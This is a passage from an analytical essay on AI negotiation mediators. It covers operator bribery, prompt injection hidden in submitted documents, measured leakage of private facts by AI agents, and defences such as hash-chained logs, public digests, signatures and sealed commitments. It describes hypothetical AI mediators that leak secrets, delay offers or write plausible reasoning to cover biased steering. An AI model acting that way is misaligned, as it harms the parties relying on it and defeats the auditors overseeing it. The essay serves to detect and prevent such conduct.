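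The mediator and the party it favors can also make their deal before the mediator has learned anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes payment to stop monitoring. A mediator could similarly agree not to ask whether the seller urgently needs to clear her warehouse. If the buyer later asked what the mediator had concealed, it could truthfully answer that it never knew how urgently she needed to sell.

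### What limits the bribe

The seller gains 19 when the price rises from 80 to 99, so she will pay at most 19 for the tip. Secrecy makes her payment worth less to the mediator's operator. If she has to pay in favours, and a favour that costs her 1 is worth only 0.5 to the operator, her best offer is worth 9.5. An operator with a 10% chance of getting caught and forfeiting a deposit of 100 should refuse, because its expected loss is 10.

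The seller also has to trust the tip. She can't check that the buyer's limit is 100, and if it is really 90, she will lose the sale by holding out for 99. She could insist on paying only after she gets a good price, but then the operator has to trust her, and neither can sue the other for breaking the agreement.

The operator could also use its power against the seller. In the earlier example, it could safely announce any price from 70 to 90, so it could demand payment from her for announcing the correct price of 80. She would pay up to 10 to avoid a price of 70. A rule that punishes every secret payment equally would then discourage victims of extortion from coming forward.

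Even a small bribe can defeat an incentive that would keep a lone adviser honest. *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (Segal-Halevi, Alkoby and colleagues, 2019) shows how an owner can get a truthful valuation from one expert whose answer nobody can check. The owner secretly draws a price, and the expert has to buy the object at that price if it is no higher than the expert's stated valuation. Overstating the value risks paying too much, and understating it may mean missing a bargain. This requires an expert who would benefit from owning the object, as a car dealer valuing a car would but a company running an AI mediator usually wouldn't.

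The method also assumes that nobody else is paying the expert. Suppose the owner draws the price evenly from 0 to 100 in 5% of cases, and otherwise sets it at either 50 or 100. An expert who says 95 for an object worth 75 loses money only if the price falls between those two figures. That happens 1% of the time, with an average loss of 10, so the lie costs the expert 0.1 on average. A seller who wanted a high valuation could easily pay the expert more than that.

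### Rewards for reporting

The buyer's best chance may be to make it profitable for the seller to report the mediator. Suppose she has agreed to pay the operator 5 of her extra 19, which leaves her 14 better off than at a price of 80. The parties' contract could require the operator to put down a deposit and promise part of it to anyone who proves a leak. If a leak were proven, the sale would go ahead at 80. The seller would then gain more by reporting the leak than by staying quiet if the reward were more than 14.

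The reward may work even if nobody claims it, because the operator can't be sure how a seller will react to an offer. If the operator would earn 5 from a seller who keeps quiet and lose a deposit of 45 to one who reports the offer, it can expect to profit only if the chance of a report is below 5/(5 + 45), or 10%.

The seller's word alone can't be enough to earn the reward, or sellers would accuse honest mediators to collect it. If the mediator leaks the buyer's secret to the seller, the secret itself can be evidence. For example, when the buyer gives his limit as 100.37 and the seller can produce that figure, she probably didn't guess it. A buyer and seller who could talk secretly could stage a leak and split the reward, so the scheme suits parties who can't communicate except through the mediator.

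For an AI mediator, these incentives apply to the company that operates it. If the seller gains control of the software without the operator's knowledge, she doesn't need to pay a bribe, and nobody at the company knows enough to report her. A reward for reporting would then have to persuade someone in her own organisation.

### How an AI mediator comes to favour a side

One party may own the mediator or provide most of its income. The operator could then write that party's interests into the mediator's instructions, but the software could also come to favour a major client without anyone planning it. A client with 500 cases a year has 500 chances to complain about a result, so an operator that adjusts its software after complaints will gradually adjust it in that client's favour.

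A party may also hide instructions in the documents it submits. This attack, known as *prompt injection*, works when a language model follows instructions in text that it should only read. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI agents that trade and make payments, describes a similar weakness in systems where an AI evaluator decides whether a seller has delivered what was agreed. The evaluator lets strangers trust each other with work that no fixed rule could assess, but it also gives attackers a new target. A mediator is an especially valuable target because it holds both sides' secrets.

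A mediator can defer to the more insistent side without being attacked. A party that expects the mediator to believe it will claim to be ready to walk away, whether or not that is true. A mediator that takes such claims at face value will favour whoever makes the stronger ones. A seller with a lawyer, or an AI agent of her own, can also send ten well-argued messages for each one from the buyer. But a seller who benefits from this deference may not know it and has no secret agreement to protect, so she is more likely to compare notes honestly with the buyer than a seller who has one.

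Finally, the mediator may leak what one side told it. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured leaks by AI agents that acted for one person, for instance in a rental negotiation. Each agent had private facts that the other side could exploit. A second model, which hadn't seen those facts, tried to infer them from the agent's reply. The leakage score is the share of facts it recovered, weighted by how damaging each one was. In separate tests, agents had to choose the best option for their user after reading real evidence mixed with planted material, such as fabricated endorsements and false urgency.

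| Model | Leakage score | Right choice despite planted material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 87.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to be loyal | 12.5% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted to be loyal | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after loyalty training | 5.6% | 71.3% |

Prompting the two commercial models to be loyal made little difference, but training a much smaller model against an opponent greatly reduced its leakage. The trained models' remaining leaks were mostly supporting facts that nobody had asked for. Some of the wrong choices may have been unrelated to the planted material. Both commercial models now have stronger successors.

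Huang and colleagues tested agents that each had one person to protect, whereas a mediator has to help both sides while keeping each side's secrets from the other. If the seller asks whether she should hold out for 95 and the mediator says that patience may pay off, she has learned most of what she wanted to know about the buyer's limit. To protect the buyer, the mediator would have to give the same answer whatever his limit was, which would make the answer useless to her.

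### Why a biased mediator may be more believable

Some political scientists argue that bias can help a mediator. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, compares two warnings. In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig correctly warned Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but they didn't believe him. Haig admitted that his sympathies were with the British. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Victor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and Russian officials warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed the warning because of Russia's reputation for supporting Serbia, though he acknowledges that another scholar disputes this account of Russia's position.

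More surprisingly, Kydd argues that a neutral mediator would have had the same trouble as Haig. Suppose a seller must choose between demanding 95 and settling for 80, and only the mediator knows whether the buyer can pay 95. A mediator that earns a flat fee for each settlement will always advise 80, because the buyer is sure to accept it, so the seller learns nothing from its advice. A mediator on commission earns more at 95, so it will recommend 95 whenever the buyer can pay it. If it advises 80 instead, the seller has good reason to believe that the buyer can't pay 95.

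Too much bias makes the advice unreliable again. Suppose the mediator isn't sure what the buyer can pay. The seller gains 35 at a price of 95 and 20 at a price of 80, so she should hold out for 95 only if the chance that he can pay it is above 57% (20/35). A mediator that earned a share of only the amount above 75 would get four times as much at 95 as at 80, so it would tell her to hold out whenever the chance was above 25%. In Kydd's model, too, a mediator tells the truth only if its bias lies between a lower and an upper limit.

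A flat fee therefore gives the mediator a reason to exaggerate how tough each side is. The buyer may still prefer a flat-fee mediator to one on the seller's side. The seller believes a mediator on her side when it advises her to settle, because she knows it would have told her if the buyer could pay more. When he can pay 100, the mediator does tell her he can pay more, which costs him 19.

Kydd assumes that the mediator has information about the other side, perhaps from its own intelligence services. Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, objects that mediators learn such things mainly by talking to the parties, as Haig did with the British government. In Salamanca's model, one side has a secret and the other makes the decision. The mediator commits to a publicly known plan for what it will pass on, and a biased mediator chooses the plan that is best for one side.

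Bias usually doesn't change the result in this model. It matters when the parties' interests are far apart but the side with the secret is unlikely to gain by lying. In that case, a mediator that favours the decision-maker can still help, while one that favours the side with the secret protects that side by passing on nothing useful. Salamanca also describes a model by Rauchhaus that closely resembles Kydd's but finds that impartial mediators do better than biased ones. Kydd defines a biased mediator as one that shares one side's preferences, while Rauchhaus defines it as one whose ideal outcome lies outside the range between what the two sides want.

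### Evidence from international conflicts

The evidence from real conflicts is also disputed. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson, 2013) summarises Svensson's studies of civil wars since 1989, in which mediators who favoured the government were particularly successful at bringing about settlements. Svensson argues that governments fear rebels will misuse the recognition and power a deal gives them, and that rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator from the government's side. Mediators who favoured the rebels had no such effect, but the agreements they reached more often included political power-sharing and security guarantees from outsiders. Mediators who favoured the government more often secured amnesties for its side, which Svensson warns can let human-rights abusers go free.

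Beber (2012) argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. If so, we can learn little about what a different mediator would have achieved in the same war by comparing the mediators who took part. Menninga (2024) finds in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* that teams with a mediator biased toward each side were more likely to reach an agreement, but only when the team was small.

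The favoured side doesn't always get the better deal. Kydd's theory predicts that it will make larger concessions, because it is the side that believes the mediator. Kydd cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which the challenger did worse if it was allied with the mediator. However, many of those mediators were great powers that could have pressured their allies.

These studies offer limited support for a biased AI mediator. They mostly count agreements or the provisions in them, and by that measure the sale at 99 is a success. A mediating state can also promise troops or pressure its ally to keep a bargain. Svensson thinks biased mediators help in four ways, of which revealing information is the one software could most easily take over.

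### Open and hidden partiality

Serbia and NATO both knew which side Russia favoured. In Kydd's model, whether the other side knows about the bias makes no difference, because that side tells the mediator nothing. But that knowledge matters a great deal when the mediator learns the buyer's limit from the buyer.

If the buyer knows that the mediator works for the seller, he can keep his limit to himself. Suppose the seller then knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 120. If she makes a single demand *p*, her expected gain is

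(*p* − 60) × (120 − *p*)/60

which is highest at *p* = 90. The buyer accepts and pays 90 instead of 99, so knowing about the bias saves him 9. But half of all possible buyers would refuse to pay 90, even though their limits are above her limit of 60. Open partiality protects the buyer's secret at the cost of some good deals.

A warning has to reach the buyer before he confides in the mediator, and it has to make him act differently. The sponsorship labels in the book experiment reduced the chatbot's influence only slightly, perhaps because shoppers had no particular precaution to take. A warning such as "This mediator works for the seller, so don't tell it your limit" would be more useful than a general statement about who pays the fees. But an operator can give such a warning only if it knows about the bias, and it may not know about an instruction hidden in the seller's documents.

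## What can a log of the mediation prove?

If the buyer and seller ever discuss the price of 90 with each other, either can lie about what they told the mediator. A log made during the mediation could settle what each of them said, and would let an outsider check the mediator's conduct without relying on anyone's memory. But the operator usually writes the log, and the operator's own conduct may be in question. The log's value therefore depends on whether the operator can leave out entries, change them later or show each party a different version.

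### What to record

| Entry | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every message in and out, word for word | Whether the mediator reworded an offer or left part of it out |
| Every document the model read | Whether someone hid instructions in one |
| Model version, instructions and random settings | Whether the operator changed them for this case |
| Times of arrival and sending | Whether an offer waited until after Friday |
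| Signed receipts | Whether the operator dropped or backdated an entry |

The operator writes the entry that names the model, so a reviewer who doubts it has to run that version again.

Ordinary software for building AI agents doesn't keep such a log automatically. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined four widely used frameworks and standards and found that none provides by default a complete record that is tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it are visible. Their company sells security software for agents, so it has an interest in this finding.

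### How a hash chain works

A *hash function* turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a *digest*. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same digest, and even a tiny change to the text gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest.

A *hash chain* ties each entry in a log to all the earlier ones. Suppose the log of the sale has three entries:

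1. The seller tells the mediator that her limit is 60.
2. The buyer tells the mediator that his limit is 100.
3. The mediator announces a price of 90.

The software hashes the first entry, then hashes the result together with the second entry, and so on:

*h*₁ = H(entry 1)

*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2)

*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3)

If the operator later changes the seller's limit to 80 to make the price look right, *h*₁ changes, and so do *h*₂ and *h*₃. Anyone who kept the original *h*₃ can recompute the chain from the altered log and see that the final hash doesn't match. They need to keep only 32 bytes, however long the log is.

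The person who receives the latest digest has to be outside the operator's control, because the operator can recompute the whole chain in less than a second, and an altered log with new digests is as consistent as the original. A hash chain therefore proves only that nobody has changed the entries since an outsider received the latest digest.

The chain also can't prove that the log is complete. If the mediator told the seller that the buyer could pay 100 and never recorded the message, the chain will still be intact.

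### Receipts for missing entries

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, partly addresses the problem of missing entries. Websites use certificates to prove their identity, and one issued to the wrong person lets an impostor pose as the real site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains that a log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. Anyone who has the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log's operator can't provide it, the timestamp is evidence of a fault.

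A mediation service could likewise send a signed receipt for every message it accepts, and put a number and a time on every message it delivers. In the Friday example, the seller would have a receipt showing that she sent her offer on Thursday. The operator could not then change the log to show that the offer arrived on Monday.

Web browsers can refuse certificates that come without a timestamp, which gives the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log them all. The parties to a mediation could similarly agree that an offer without a receipt isn't binding. That would get offers logged, but not a secret tip to the seller, which helps her whether or not it binds anyone. A receipt exposes a missing entry only if its holder wants to complain, and the seller doesn't want to complain about the tip.

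### A separate log for each party

Even a complete log may not be the only one. In a *split view*, two parties see different records, each internally consistent. For example, the buyer's log could list the seller's limit as 80, while the seller's log lists the buyer's limit as 120. Both logs would have valid hash chains and end with a price of 90, so each party would see an innocent explanation for the price.

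Computer scientists have studied this problem in shared file storage. In *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) present a file system for people who don't trust the server that stores their files. Its users can detect any tampering as long as they see each other's changes. One motive was a 2003 break-in at Debian, a free operating system, which forced administrators to freeze development for several days while they looked for damage.

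In the simplest version that Li and colleagues describe, the server keeps a history of everything the users have done. Each time users add to it, they check that their own last action is still there and then sign the entire history. The server can't forge a change because it doesn't have the users' keys, but it can hide one. Suppose Alice changes a file and signs a history that includes her change. If the server shows Bob the history without it, he reads the old version of the file and signs a history that lacks her change.

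Neither history is a continuation of the other. From then on, the server can't show Alice or Bob anything new that the other does, because the signed history that comes with it would reveal the deception. Under this guarantee, called *fork consistency*, the server can split users into groups with separate histories but can't rejoin them unnoticed. Mazières and Shasha (2002) had already pointed out in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage* that users who communicate online can easily detect such a split.

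Two colleagues would probably notice as soon as one mentioned the new file, but parties who communicate only through a mediator may never find out. The mediator can rewrite each message instead of forwarding a signed original that would reveal the other history. According to Li and colleagues, no stronger guarantee than fork consistency is possible without a trusted party online.

Certificate Transparency has the same weakness. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat their auditing methods by serving different versions of itself to different clients, so clients still have to trust it. Clients could detect this by comparing the digests they receive, which is known as "gossip", but the standard doesn't define how to do it.

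Li and colleagues suggest adding a small trusted machine that updates a single file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that any split between them is at most five seconds old. The machine doesn't need to read the other files.

### Thirty-two bytes on a public board

Separated parties can get similar protection from a *public board*, where anyone can read the same entries and the mediator cannot alter them. The mediator posts the log's digest there, and each party checks that it matches the log they were shown.

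The parties have to do this without reading each other's confidential entries. Certificate Transparency uses a structure called a *Merkle tree*, which combines digests in pairs until only one is left. For a log with four entries, the calculation is:

left = H(H(seller's limit), H(buyer's limit))

right = H(H(price sent to seller), H(price sent to buyer))

top = H(left, right)

To check that the log contains his limit, the buyer needs only the digest of the seller's limit and the digest called "right". He hashes his own entry, combines the hash with the first digest and then with the second, and compares the result with the 32 bytes on the board. In a log with a million entries, he would need 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Each entry should include a long random number. Otherwise the buyer could discover the seller's limit by hashing 60, 61, 62 and so on until one matched the seller's digest.

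Suppose the mediator has prepared two false logs as well as the true one. The digests here are invented:

| Log | Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Price | Digest begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the buyer | 80 | 100 | 90 | 3f9a |
| For the seller | 60 | 120 | 90 | c417 |
| True log | 60 | 100 | 90 | 8be2 |

The board shows one digest for each case. If the mediator posts 3f9a, the seller's calculation gives c417, so she knows there is a second log. If it posts c417, the buyer finds out instead. To satisfy both of them, the mediator has to post the digest of a log that contains both true limits.

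Both checks then succeed, even though the price is wrong. The board alone can't reveal this, but it forces the mediator to keep one log for everyone. Any reviewer who opens that log will see limits of 60 and 100 and know that the price should have been 80. But the mediator might put all four limits, true and false, into the log and show each reviewer only the pair that suits it. To prevent this, the board should also give the number of entries, and the reviewer should insist on seeing them all.

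The parties need to compare all 64 characters. If they checked only the first eight, an operator could make small changes to the wording of two logs until those characters matched. This would take roughly 100,000 attempts, which a computer can make in about a second.

The board can also establish the order of events. Suppose the mediator asks for the seller's limit first and posts a digest of it before the buyer says anything. If the mediator later tells the seller that the buyer can pay 100, she can't change the record to show that she asked for 98 from the start. This protects only the buyer, since the mediator could still tell him the seller's limit before he gives his own. To protect both, each party would have to seal its limit before the mediator could read either.

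### When a board is possible

The parties can read the board but can't write on it, so they can't use it to send each other offers or threats. The digest reveals nothing about what anyone said. A newspaper could serve as the board even for two governments that refuse to speak, since both can buy it and the 64-character digest would fit in a small advertisement.

A board doesn't work if the mediator controls what a party sees on it. An AI agent that can reach the outside world only through the mediator's software sees whatever digest that software supplies. The same is true of a person who checks the board in the operator's own app. A government that filters its citizens' internet access could also show them a false copy of the board.

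If the talks are secret, posting a new digest after every exchange would reveal that something was happening. The service could instead post one digest a day covering all its cases. A split could then go unnoticed for up to a day, so the parties should wait for the day's digest before they sign anything.

If no board is available, each party can keep the last signed digest it received from the operator. The buyer and seller could compare digests if they meet when the buyer collects the item. Two different signed digests for the same completed log would prove that the operator had kept two versions. The comparison would come too late to prevent the sale, but the risk of it might deter the operator.

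### Who may read the log?

Matching digests show that the parties have the same log, but someone still has to read it to find out what the mediator did. If the parties read all of it, they lose the privacy that made them candid. Many legal systems restrict how statements made in mediation can be used in court, partly to protect that candour. A complete log threatens this privacy more than a human mediator's notes usually do, because it records word for word everything each side told the mediator but wanted to keep from the other.

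An independent auditor bound to secrecy is usually the best choice. The auditor can open both parties' files, apply the promised rule and report only whether the mediator followed it. Even a short report can reveal private information. A buyer who learns from the auditor that the correct price was 80 can work out that the seller's limit was 60, but he could have done the same if the mediator had honestly announced 80. When a mediator relies on judgement, the log may contain fears and admissions that nobody could infer from the outcome, so the auditor has to be more careful about what to disclose.

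Auditors can pick cases at random without waiting for a complaint. If they pick after the service has posted the digests, it is too late for the operator to alter the files. If the operator broke an exact rule in 60 cases, an auditor who opened 5% of all files would have about a 95% chance of opening at least one of them.

A court can order the operator to produce the log and pay compensation, but the other party will normally see the evidence, and the public may too. The parties could agree beforehand that an auditor will read the log first and that a court should see only the entries relevant to the complaint. The Merkle tree would let the court confirm that those entries came from the original log without seeing the rest. But entries can mislead out of context, and the court might not accept the restriction.

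The parties could also seal the log for several years, by which time the buyer's limit may no longer be sensitive. But by then the operator may have retired the model, so nobody could run the case again. Deleting the log gives the most privacy. People could still use the digest on the board to detect a forged copy, but not to recover the original.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this category.

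According to Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026), the draft counts mediation as alternative dispute resolution but sets two conditions. A dispute-resolution body must use the system in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and the system's purpose must be to help that body interpret the facts and the law and apply the law to the case.

A mediator is more likely to qualify as high-risk if it assesses the strength of each side's legal case, especially if its settlements are binding. One that only picks the midpoint between the two sides' limits would probably not qualify, because it doesn't apply any law. The European Commission does not consider software that transcribes court hearings high-risk, but software that also summarises or selects the key arguments may be. By analogy, an AI that summarises each side's case is closer to the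 high-risk category than one that relays messages word for word.

It is also unclear who would have to comply. Aceris Law reports that sixteen arbitration institutions objected to the draft in July 2026, arguing that they administer cases but don't decide them. The rules are about software that assists a dispute-resolution body, so they fit an AI that mediates without a human even less well.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. None of these articles requires a hash chain, a public digest or a copy for the parties.

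These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private AI mediator launched in 2026 could therefore avoid the logging duty for years. Parties who want a log they can verify will have to ask for one in their contract.

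### What a complete log leaves open

If the log is complete and both parties have the same digest, an auditor who reads every entry could prove that the mediator had misapplied a formula or altered an offer. The auditor would also find any instruction from an operator to favour the seller, or any command hidden in one of her documents, but there would be no such entry for a preference the mediator acquired in training.

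The log also can't prove that a summary was fair or unfair. In the warehouse example, the auditor can compare the seller's letter with the summary and see that the mediator moved the collection date to the end. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether this was misleading. The chatbots that steered shoppers toward sponsored books rarely invented facts, so an auditor reading one of those conversations might find nothing clearly wrong.

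A log can show how long the mediator held an offer, but it may not show why. For example, it might show that an offer arrived on Thursday and went out on Monday, after the mediator had asked the seller to confirm a delivery date. The mediator may have needed the date, or it may have asked so that the buyer's other offer would expire in the meantime. If the parties have agreed that the mediator must pass on every offer within an hour, the auditor can identify a violation without knowing the reason for the delay.

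Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the log can include it. Suppose the model wrote that it would hold the offer until the seller confirmed the delivery date. The log proves that the model wrote this before the delay, but not that the missing date caused the delay. A model can produce a sensible explanation for a biased choice. If the model had written that it was waiting for Friday to pass, the auditor would have strong evidence of steering, but the absence of such a sentence proves little. The auditor could learn more by rerunning the case with the delivery date already in the offer, to see whether the model still waits until Monday.

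## How can a party check that its messages were passed on unaltered?

An auditor reads a log after the deal, but a buyer who receives a demand for 90 would rather know at once whether the seller made it. He can often check this with cryptography, provided he first gets one piece of information that did not come from the mediator.

### What a signature proves

A *digital signature* uses two linked keys. The seller keeps her *private key* secret and gives out the matching *public key*. Her software combines the private key with the text of her offer to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the text. If the mediator changes the 80 in her offer to 90, the check fails.

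A valid signature shows that someone with the seller's private key signed exactly this text. It doesn't show that the text is true or recent, or that she sent nothing else. The mediator could deliver an offer she has since withdrawn, or drop one. To guard against this, each signed message should include the recipient's name, the date, an expiry date, a serial number and the number of the last message received. A buyer who gets messages 4 and 6 then knows that 5 is missing. If the mediator drops the latest message, the buyer sees no gap, but the seller will notice that he never acknowledges it. If the mediator holds Thursday's offer until Monday, the buyer can tell from the date that the mediator delayed it, though by then he has lost his other offer.

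Signatures also take away some of the privacy that mediation depends on. A buyer who receives a signed offer of 70 can show it to the seller's other customers as proof. To avoid this, the parties can share a secret key and use it to compute a code for each message. Only the two of them can compute the code, so the buyer knows that a message he didn't write came from the seller. He can't prove that to anyone else, because he could have computed the code himself.

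Any rewording invalidates a signature. If the mediator softens a seller's angry letter, she has to approve and sign the new version. The buyer can then treat everything unsigned as the mediator's words. A seller who wants to suggest a concession without committing herself can leave it unsigned, but the buyer can't tell such a hint from one the mediator invented.

### False keys

All of this assumes that the buyer has the seller's real public key. If he got it from the mediator, he may not.

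The mediator can create two key pairs. It gives the buyer one public key, claiming it is the seller's, and gives the seller the other, claiming it is the buyer's. When the seller signs an offer of 80, the mediator reads it, writes a demand for 90 and signs that with the private key that matches the public key it gave the buyer. The buyer checks the signature and finds it valid. Encryption fails in the same way, because each party encrypts its messages with one of the mediator's keys, so the mediator can read them.

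When a mediator secretly alters the messages it relays, cryptographers call it a *man-in-the-middle attack*. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2024) point out in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* that an auctioneer can do much the same when bidders can reach each other only through the auctioneer. The parties can't solve the problem by asking each other about their cryptographic keys through the mediator, since it can rewrite the questions and the answers.

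The parties need *independently verified keys*, which they exchanged or can check without the mediator. A single contact is enough, even if it took place years earlier. Two companies could print their public keys in a contract, and two governments could exchange keys while they still have embassies in each other's capitals. The mediator must also have no access to their private keys. If its app creates and stores a party's private key, the operator can sign messages as that party.

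Parties who have never been in contact can use a public board. The mediator posts both public keys there, and each party checks that the board lists its own key, and no other, under its name. Each can then rely on the other's entry. The board has to use real names. If it listed only case numbers, the mediator could open one case with the real buyer and an invented seller, and another with the real seller and an invented buyer, and each party would still find its own key correctly listed. Real names could reveal that the two are negotiating, so the board should ideally list many people's keys, whether or not they are in talks.

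### Sealing both limits

Once the parties have each other's keys, they can apply the split-the-difference rule themselves. But if the buyer reveals his limit of 100 first, the seller can claim that hers is 98 and get a price of 99. A *commitment*, or seal, prevents this by fixing a number before anyone reveals it:

1. The seller hashes her limit of 60 together with a long random number and sends the digest, which is her seal. The buyer does the same with 100. Both sign their seals.
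2. Each waits for the other's seal.
3. Each reveals the limit and the random number.
4. Each hashes what the other revealed, checks it against the seal, and calculates (60 + 100)/2 = 80.

As in the log, the random number stops anyone from guessing the limit. Nobody can later reveal a different limit from the one they sealed, because that would require finding two inputs with the same digest. The mediator carries all the messages but has nothing to decide. If neither party has told it a limit in conversation, it can't tell the seller the buyer's limit in time for her to use it, because she has already sealed her own limit of 60 when the mediator first sees the buyer's 100.

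Some sealing methods are unsafe for this purpose because a party can alter a seal without opening it, though other methods prevent this. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, describe an unsafe method in which the seal for a number *m* is *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ, where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is the random number. A seller who received the buyer's seal for 100 could divide it by *g*² to make a valid seal for 98, without knowing either number, and send it back as her own. When the buyer revealed his 100 and his *r*, she could open her seal, and the price would be 99.

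Opening the seals gives the parties this certainty, but they lose some privacy if the sale fails. After a successful sale they lose none, because a seller who knows her own limit of 60 and an honest midpoint of 80 can already work out the buyer's limit (2 × 80 − 60 = 100). If the buyer's limit were 55, an honest mediator would say only that there was no overlap, and the seller would learn that he couldn't pay 60. With the seals opened, she would also learn that his limit is exactly 55.

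A party can also refuse to open its seal. The seller could wait until she saw the buyer's figure of 100, break off the talks, and come back a week later demanding 99. That would gain her 19, so each party should first put down a deposit of more than 19, which it forfeits to the other party if it doesn't open its seal.

Seals limit even a mediator that has supplied false keys, because it has to send each party a false seal before that party reveals anything. Suppose the buyer's limit is 100, the seller's is 60, and the mediator seals 80 as the limit of both invented opponents. The buyer calculates (80 + 100)/2 = 90 and the seller (60 + 80)/2 = 70. If the money passes through the mediator, it keeps the difference of 20, but if the buyer pays the seller directly, the two will discover the mismatch. The mediator would also have lost the sale if the buyer's limit had been 75. To get both parties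 to 90, it would have to send the buyer a sealed 80 and the seller a sealed 120, which requires knowing both true limits in advance. A mediator that has already talked privately with each side may well know them.

### Invented bidders

Under Akbarpour and Li's trilemma, a one-round auction can't be both credible and strategy-proof. Ferreira and Weinberg avoid this limit by using seals and adding a second round. In the first round, bidders send sealed bids, and the auctioneer forwards every seal to every bidder. In the second, the bidders open their seals, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

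An auctioneer can still cheat by inventing bidders and revealing their sealed bids only when that raises its revenue. In one example, the only real buyer values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and an honest auctioneer earns 1. A dishonest auctioneer can earn 1.5 on average by sealing a false bid of 2. If the buyer bids 2, the auctioneer opens the false bid and charges 2. If the buyer bids 1, the auctioneer leaves the false bid sealed, as though that bidder had lost the connection, and charges 1.

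Ferreira and Weinberg's solution is to fine anyone who doesn't open a sealed bid and give the money to the winner. With a fine of 1, the auctioneer still earns 2 from a buyer who bid 2. From a buyer who bid 1, it collects 1 and pays 1. Its average profit is back to 1, the same as an honest auctioneer's. They prove that a fine equal to the best reserve price is enough if very high valuations are sufficiently rare. When they are more common, even an enormous fine may not work, because the auctioneer can seal several extremely high false bids, profit hugely when the buyer's bid is high, and hardly ever pay.

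This design relies on the auctioneer to forward the seals honestly. Chitra and colleagues show how an auctioneer can exploit that. Anna and Ben each send a sealed bid. The auctioneer forwards Ben's seal to Anna but doesn't tell Ben that she exists. It then asks Anna to open her seal and learns that she bid, say, 80. Next, it invents a third bidder and sends Ben a sealed bid of 85 in that bidder's name. If Ben bid 100, he pays 85 instead of 80. Both think they took part in an honest auction, Anna against Ben and Ben against the invented bidder.

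The trick depends on showing people different things at different times. If everyone sends seals over a broadcast channel, Ben sees Anna's seal, and the auctioneer can't add a bid once the sealing period has ended for everyone. Chitra and colleagues prove that broadcasting makes the auction credible in many cases where forwarding does not, including some where very high valuations are fairly common. Broadcasting still fails in the most extreme cases, and the deposits may have to be large. It only makes inventing a bidder unprofitable and doesn't show that a bidder exists.

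Separated parties can't broadcast, because a channel both could write to freely would let them negotiate directly. But the mediator could post all the seals on a public board, and each party could refuse to open its own seal until it appeared on the board.

### Evidence for what an agent reports

A signature doesn't show whether the sender is telling the truth. An AI agent that negotiates for the seller might report that she approved a price of 90 when she approved 80 or no price. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a system that requires evidence for such reports. A separate service, the *signer*, holds all the keys and keeps a log that the agent can't write to. When a person approves something, or a tool runs under outside supervision, the signer records it. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message, and the receiver checks that they are genuine and match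 the claim.

Each claim then counts as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's word never counts as proven. The system handles four kinds of claim. The most important in a negotiation is that a named person approved an action. The other three are that a software test passed, that the agent contacted a certain internet address, and that it wrote a certain file.

Ghosh tested Proof-Carrying Messages on 926 messages, 712 of which were lies. A receiver that checked nothing accepted all 712, and one that checked only the signature accepted 643. Proof-Carrying Messages accepted 10, all of which cited real but outdated evidence, such as a test that passed before someone changed the code. A seller's agent could likewise cite the seller's Monday approval of a price after she withdrew it on Wednesday, unless the approval had expired.

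The system missed two of the four targets that Ghosh had set in advance. It was meant to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had proper evidence (it proved 97.4%). Ghosh designed both the system and the lies, so an independent attacker might find other lies that it accepts. The test also exposed some faults in the system, such as a version that accepted a person's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 request. Ghosh then added a check that the approval covers the request.

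If the mediator's operator runs the signer, the records are only as trustworthy as the operator. The sender also chooses which records to attach, so the system can't prove that nothing else happened. A mediator could use it to prove that the seller approved 80, but not that it never told her the buyer's limit.

### Proving which model ran

When the mediator writes its own proposals, the parties may want to know which model wrote them and under what instructions. The operator can prove this with special hardware or with mathematics.

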